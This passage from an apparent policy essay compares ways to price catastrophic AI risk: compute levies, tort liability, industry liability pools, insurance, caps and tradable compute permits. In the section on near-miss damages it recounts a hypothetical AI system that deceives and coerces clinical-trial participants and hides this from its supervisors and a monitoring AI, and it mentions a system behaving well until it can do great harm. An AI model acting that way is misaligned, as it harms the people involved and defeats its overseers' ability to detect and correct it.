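A developer could treat a levy the same way. AI companies are now restrained partly by some staff and founders who worry about catastrophe, and a manager who could reply that the company had already paid for the risk might win the argument more easily. A low levy would be worst, because it would remove the guilt without charging much for the harm. The day-care result also suggests that repealing a failed levy might not restore the old restraint.

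None of the bank studies can settle this. Banks did take more risk in their assets after the levies, but the extra room under their capital rules explains that even if bankers felt no differently about risk. A company deciding on a billion-dollar training run is also more likely than a parent to respond to the price. And a corrective tax is, in one sense, supposed to be a licence, since a paint factory that pays $25 a batch may go on making smoke.

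Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that is more useful for designing a levy. The parents' contracts had not specified a penalty for lateness, and parents learned from the small fine that it would be no worse than 10 shekels. If a levy replaced safety rules, developers would likewise learn that they faced nothing worse than paying it. They would be much less likely to draw that conclusion if a developer that had paid in full could still lose its permission to release a model and still owed damages for any harm the model caused.

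## Other ways to put a price on the same risk

Legal liability already puts a price on the harm developers cause, because victims can sue them for damages. It applies after the harm, while a levy applies before it. A government could also fix the total amount of training compute and let companies trade shares of it, or decide directly which training runs may go ahead. All of these target the same externality as the levy, but they have different weaknesses.

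### Paying after the harm

A court can charge a developer the right amount without anyone having estimated the danger beforehand. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, illustrates the advantage with oil tankers. Suppose a voyage does $1,000 of expected harm if the tanker has a strong hull and $9,000 if it has a weak one. If the two kinds are equally common and the tax office can count only voyages, its best tax is the average, $5,000 per voyage. Safe ships then sail too little, dangerous ones sail too much, and no owner saves tax by strengthening a hull. If owners instead pay for the harm from every spill, they expect to pay $1,000 or $9,000 a voyage, even though no official knows either figure, and a stronger hull saves them money.

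A flat levy on compute has the same weakness as the tax on voyages, and risk weights are an attempt to repair it.

Legal liability works less well when victims don't sue or can't show who harmed them. If owners pay for only 60 percent of the harm, they expect to pay $600 or $5,400 a voyage and sail too often. Shavell concludes that the best policy is for courts to make owners pay in full whenever possible and for a tax to cover only the remaining harm. If all the ships were alike and a voyage did $5,000 of expected harm, that tax would be $2,000.

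This assumes that owners can afford the damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers those who can't. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm as though it did $30,000. A utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. It might then spend too little on running the plant safely.

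Even the richest AI developers may be unable to pay for the harm they could cause. Friedman, who proposed sharing legal liability among AI companies, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If a training run raises the probability of an equally costly pandemic by one in a million, the expected harm is $16 million. Under liability, a developer worth $1 trillion would expect to pay at most $1 million of that, and one worth $50 billion at most $50,000, because neither can pay more than it is worth. A levy would charge both developers $16 million, which both could pay, because it is based on the expected harm and not on the actual damage.

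For extinction, legal liability adds nothing at all. No court would be left to award damages, and the developer would already have lost everything.

A developer's incentive to take care also depends on which liability rule courts apply. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and an $80 million precaution would halve that chance. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, because it can pay at most $10 billion, so it declines. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole $100 million expected payment, so it accepts. Shavell's model also finds that defendants' inability to pay weakens the incentive to take care less under negligence than under strict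 liability. But a court can apply the negligence rule only if it knows what proper care is, and nobody yet knows that for frontier AI.

Shavell (2005) also considers requiring people to hold a minimum amount of assets before they engage in a dangerous activity. A $10 billion requirement would keep out a reckless start-up but would have no effect on the largest developers. Alongside its main proposal, *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions a scheme in which AI companies would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their model caused no safety problems within a set period. The government would already hold the money, so a developer could not avoid the penalty by going bankrupt. It could still avoid the penalty by concealing problems until the period ended, and it would never lose more than the deposit.

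### Damages for a near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil offers the most developed answer to the judgment-proof problem. He argues that if courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe, they should collect them after smaller accidents that could easily have become one. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm.

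Ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that using this system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the jury would award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

This gives up part of the advantage that legal liability had over a tax, since someone now has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil admits this is difficult but argues that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how a particular system failed. That is a good reply, since a tax official setting a rate before a training run has much less evidence.

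The award is still too small unless every deployment of this kind ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for imposing a risk worth $2 billion. Correcting for this would take an award of $20 billion, which many developers couldn't pay, so the original problem returns.

American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to let them greatly exceed ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times as large as the ordinary damages. Weil thinks that state courts could change these doctrines and that legislatures could do it faster.

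The proposal also depends on warning shots, meaning survivable accidents that reveal enough of the larger danger to justify punishing the developer. If a dangerous system behaves well until it can do enormous harm, there will be no earlier accident to sue over. Developers might also learn to prevent the lawsuits without reducing the larger danger, for example by withdrawing a deceptive system from clinical trials but keeping it in use elsewhere. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and suggests setting the highest damages for the kinds of harm that a developer can prevent only by also reducing the catastrophic risk.

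Weil considers a tax on AI risk and rejects it as the main instrument. A tax suits climate change because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same harm whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, it is much harder to say in advance what one company's action adds to the danger, but easier to trace an accident to its source afterwards. This argument is persuasive for accidents but much less so for the race between labs. In Weil's own example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that does harm. No court would hold Meta responsible, but a levy would at least have charged it for the training run.

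Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. The notice for a talk Weil gave in February still listed this requirement (Harvard College, 2026). In effect, the premium would be a levy whose rate an insurer sets. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, so it has no reason to charge for losses greater than it could pay.

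### Sharing the bill among companies

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade companies to build reactors. The act limited their liability, and since amendments in 1975 it has also made reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. The sums below are for a single accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Part of the damages | Who pays | Maximum |
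|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in all |
| Surcharge on the second part | The same owners | 5 percent, about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No limit set |

Owners pay for the first part in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for a site with one reactor as about $1.1 million in 2025. Owners pay for the second part only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Claims from an American accident have never exceeded the first part. The largest claims, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, came to about $71 million.

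The act compensates victims better than it prices risk. After a $10 billion accident at one reactor, private insurance would pay $500 million and the owner of each of the 95 reactors would owe $100 million. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay the same 1 percent of the harm as every other owner, however careless it had been. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably a stronger reason for care. The public would bear any losses above the act's limit unless Congress found the money elsewhere. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for an American accident involving three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

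Safety in the nuclear industry depends mostly on regulation. Weil therefore opposes copying the act for AI, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system.

Under Friedman's scheme for frontier developers, rivals would cover whatever the developer at fault couldn't pay, as American insurance companies do for the customers of an insurer that fails. If a developer worth $200 billion did $1 trillion of damage, it would lose everything and its rivals would together owe the other $800 billion.

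The developer at fault loses $200 billion with or without the scheme, so the scheme doesn't directly make it more careful. The scheme does give its rivals a reason to watch it, and Friedman expects most of the benefit to come from that. Companies might agree on common safety practices and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that charged careless members more. They would also have a reason to give away tools for controlling AI systems, which are hard to profit from because other companies can copy them. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such cooperation from antitrust law.

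The nuclear industry provides some support for this. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and compares their performance. But the operators also feared stricter regulation and a public backlash, so the shared payments may have had little influence on their decision.

A pool of AI companies would be much less secure than a pool of reactor operators. It would have only a handful of members, and a catastrophe caused by one would probably lower the value of all of them just as payment came due. A careful developer could go bankrupt because of a rival it had no power to stop. Friedman would normally make the other companies pay only after the company at fault had run out of money, which limits the temptation to be careless at their expense. But Friedman also allows that keeping a failing company alive might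 be better, for instance if it were close to a safety breakthrough, and suggests that rivals' payments could then be loans. Developers could easily come to rely on such exceptions.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have so far sold cover for small AI losses and have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover claims arising when an AI tool performs worse than it should. Late that year AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude harm from AI. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the American industry, has allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

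The largest developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. By late 2025, OpenAI had reportedly arranged at most about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under New York's RAISE Act. Friedman writes that commercial insurance against AI catastrophes might become available in future.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they have no record of past losses and a single fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Developers also have little reason to ask for more cover. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of damages spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A developer worth $300 billion would be in the same position if it insured against a $1 trillion accident.

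When an insurer excludes AI, nothing replaces the lost cover. All American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides other cover for those.

### Fixing the price or fixing the amount

A levy fixes the price of compute and lets developers choose how much to use, while a cap fixes the amount. If officials knew exactly what each unit of compute was worth to developers, either would give the same result, but in practice they have to guess. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows which instrument does less damage when the guess is wrong. This result is more useful for choosing a policy than his dismal theorem, which came decades later.

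Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering that number is clearly better than announcing a price for flights and seeing how many airlines respond, because too few planes would mean disaster and extra planes would be useless. The order is still wasteful, since some airlines could spare planes more cheaply than others.

Suppose officials charge an AI developer $1 million per block and expect it to stop at 100 blocks, because the hundredth is worth $11 million and costs $10 million before the levy. Each further block is worth $50,000 less than the one before. But officials have misjudged the value of every block by $500,000, and the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. Under the levy, the developer uses 110 blocks if the value is higher and 90 if it is lower. Under a cap of 100 blocks instead, it uses 100 in both cases.

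| Harm done by each extra block | Best number of blocks if they are worth more than expected | Loss from the levy's error | Loss from the cap's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the same for every block | 110 | $0 | $2.5 million |
| $50,000 more than the block before | 105 | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| $200,000 more than the block before | 102 | $8 million | $0.5 million |

In every row, the hundredth block does $1 million of harm. When all blocks are equally harmful, the levy is exactly right, because the developer should use more compute when it is more valuable. When harm rises steeply, ten extra blocks do far more damage than they are worth, so the cap is much better.

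Weitzman's formula gives the same answers. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, a set of lecture slides, sets it out as

advantage of a price over a quantity = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the error about costs, C″ is how quickly the cost of restraint rises with each block the developer gives up, and B″ is how quickly the benefit of restraint changes. B″ is negative because the first blocks given up are the most harmful. In the last row of the table, in millions of dollars, σ² is 0.25, C″ is 0.05 and B″ is −0.2. The result is −7.5, so the levy is $7.5 million worse than the cap.

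Which instrument is better depends only on the two slopes. If each additional block were worth $500,000 less than the one before, instead of $50,000 less, the same error would change the developer's choice by only one block, and the levy would be slightly better than the cap even with the steep harm. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula because it makes both instruments wrong by the same amount.

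A common argument for a cap is that AI might become dangerous suddenly, at some unknown level of capability. Whether expected harm rises steeply in that case depends on how precisely officials know the level. Suppose a $1 billion disaster happens if a run passes a certain size, and every size in the range officials consider possible is equally likely. If the range is 100 to 110 blocks, each block in it adds $100 million of expected harm and earlier blocks add none, so a cap of 100 is right. If the range is 1 to 1,000 blocks, every block adds $1 million, so a levy at that rate is right. The case for a cap is therefore strongest when tests or past incidents suggest that a particular danger is close.

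A second reason to favour a cap applies more generally. Weitzman assumes that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about harm, but with AI they are probably related, because a breakthrough that makes compute more valuable is likely to make it more dangerous as well. Suppose each block does the same harm, as in the first row, but when blocks are worth $500,000 more they also do $500,000 more harm. The right number of blocks is still 100. The cap keeps the developer at 100, while the levy lets it use ten more when blocks are more dangerous.

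For greenhouse gases, however, Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price produces several times the expected net benefit of a fixed quantity. One year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so the harm done by a tonne hardly depends on that year's total. In frontier training, by contrast, the danger could change a great deal in one year if the largest run grows fivefold annually, because the latest run would then use about 80 percent of all the compute in the series so far.

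Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extended the rule for choosing between a levy and a cap to rival governments that harm one another. He found that each does best by comparing the slopes of its own benefits and costs, provided that the uncertainties they face are independent. If a country counts only harm to its own people, that harm rises less steeply than harm to the whole world, so the country might prefer a levy when a worldwide cap would be better.

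### Permits for compute

A tradable permit system caps total use and lets developers buy and sell permits. Suppose five developers like the one in the example would each use 120 blocks without a charge, or 600 in total, and the government issues permits for only 500. Developers bid for them until the price reaches $1 million per block, and each uses 100. If each block turns out to be worth $500,000 more to developers, the permit price rises to $1.5 million and total use stays at 500.

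Three published proposals would use permits in this way, but they limit different things. Christoph's permits, the ones with risk multipliers, apply to training. A regulator would decide which runs were high-stakes and cap the total compute for these runs in a given period. Part of the proceeds from permit auctions would fund auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimate of catastrophe Gan used, recommends a much broader plan in *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise a podcast episode about the plan, countries would use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that selling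 permits to build computers and robots and sharing the money among citizens has the same effect on incomes as taxing that equipment to pay for a basic income. They think permits would be harder to evade because companies have to buy them before they build anything.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes capping only the compute that companies use to serve customers. It leaves out training out of concern that a general cap would damage research. In its model, if a permit costs as much as the computing itself, a company might use about 29 percent fewer FLOP.

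| Proposal | What the permits limit | Harm it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Misuse and weak safeguards |
| AI Futures Project | Production of computers and robots | Growth too fast to manage, and its unequal rewards |
| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Power used to run models for customers | Emissions, and the exclusion of universities and small companies |

The last of these would do nothing to prevent catastrophic training runs and might encourage them. Charging for the compute used to answer questions, but not for training, gives a developer a reason to train a larger model that needs less reasoning to answer them. The scheme also rewards efficiency without limiting the amount of computing, because the total number of allowances isn't fixed. Companies would receive free allowances in proportion to the FLOP they use, so a company that doubled its computing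 would eventually get twice as many.

Christoph's cap has a different gap. It limits the total compute for high-stakes runs, but the danger may depend on the size of the largest run. One developer could buy all 500 permits in the example and use them for a run five times the size of any that developers had planned. Trading would make this easier because permits go to whoever values them most, and in a race that may be the company most determined to win. With five buyers, a rich developer could also buy permits just to keep them from its rivals. A limit on the permits that any one run can use would solve the first problem, but it would also prevent some of the trading that makes permits cheaper than ordinary rules.

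Permits also depend on the government setting the right total. The European Union issued too many permits at first. The price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from below €5 in 2013 to above €80 by 2022, after regulators tightened the system. A levy gives developers a steadier price, which helps them plan when they order data centres years ahead.

### Rules, and a levy beneath a cap

The most direct alternative is to require permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers that submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models, and that a government be able to demand a risk assessment before a run begins. The burden would be small because few companies can do such runs, and each does only one or two a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, recommending compute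 thresholds at which development would have to pause. It rejects safety tests as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every danger. However, its thresholds would need regular revision, like the exemption threshold in a levy.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits with regulation on four considerations: who knows more about the danger, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue them, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, these considerations don't all favour the same system. Developers know much more about their models than officials do, which favours lawsuits. But developers couldn't pay for the worst harms, and people harmed by a stolen or copied model might never identify its source. Lawsuits are cheaper to administer because courts act only when something goes wrong, though this saving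 matters little if the first accident is one we can't recover from. The companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), finds that using both systems is generally better than relying on either alone.

Rules work best for precautions that everybody already understands, such as guarding a model against theft. Weil objects that rules give a company no reason to do more than they require or to look for new protections. Permission to train has a similar limit. A developer that has it pays no further charge for the risk of using more compute, so the permission gives it no reason to stop short of the maximum.

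A levy can supply that reason. Weitzman compared a single price with a single quantity for simplicity, and acknowledged that something more elaborate, such as a two-tier price, might do better than either. In the steepest case in the earlier table, the developer should use 102 blocks if they are worth more than officials expected and 98 if they are worth less. A levy of $600,000 per block combined with a cap of 102 achieves both. If blocks are worth more, the levy alone would let the developer reach 118, but the cap stops it at 102. If they are worth less, the levy stops it at 98. With more than two possible errors the match would not be exact, but the combination could still do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

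In practice, a regulator might charge for every block of FLOP above the exemption and also require permission for any run more than twice the size of the largest completed so far. Both rules would use the same FLOP count, so requiring permission would add little inspection. Officials would closely review the few runs much larger than any before and rely on the levy alone for the rest.

If the permits were tradable, the levy would reduce compute only when too many had been issued, as happened in the early years of Europe's carbon market. In the market with 500 permits, a levy of $400,000 per block would lower the price of a permit from $1 million to $600,000, and developers would still use 500 blocks.

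The levy would also have to exclude damages that developers already expect to pay. Suppose a run causes $100 million of expected harm from extinction and $20 million from survivable accidents, and courts would make the developer pay for half of the accident harm. Shavell's rule then gives a levy of $110 million. Stronger liability laws could reduce that by at most another $10 million.
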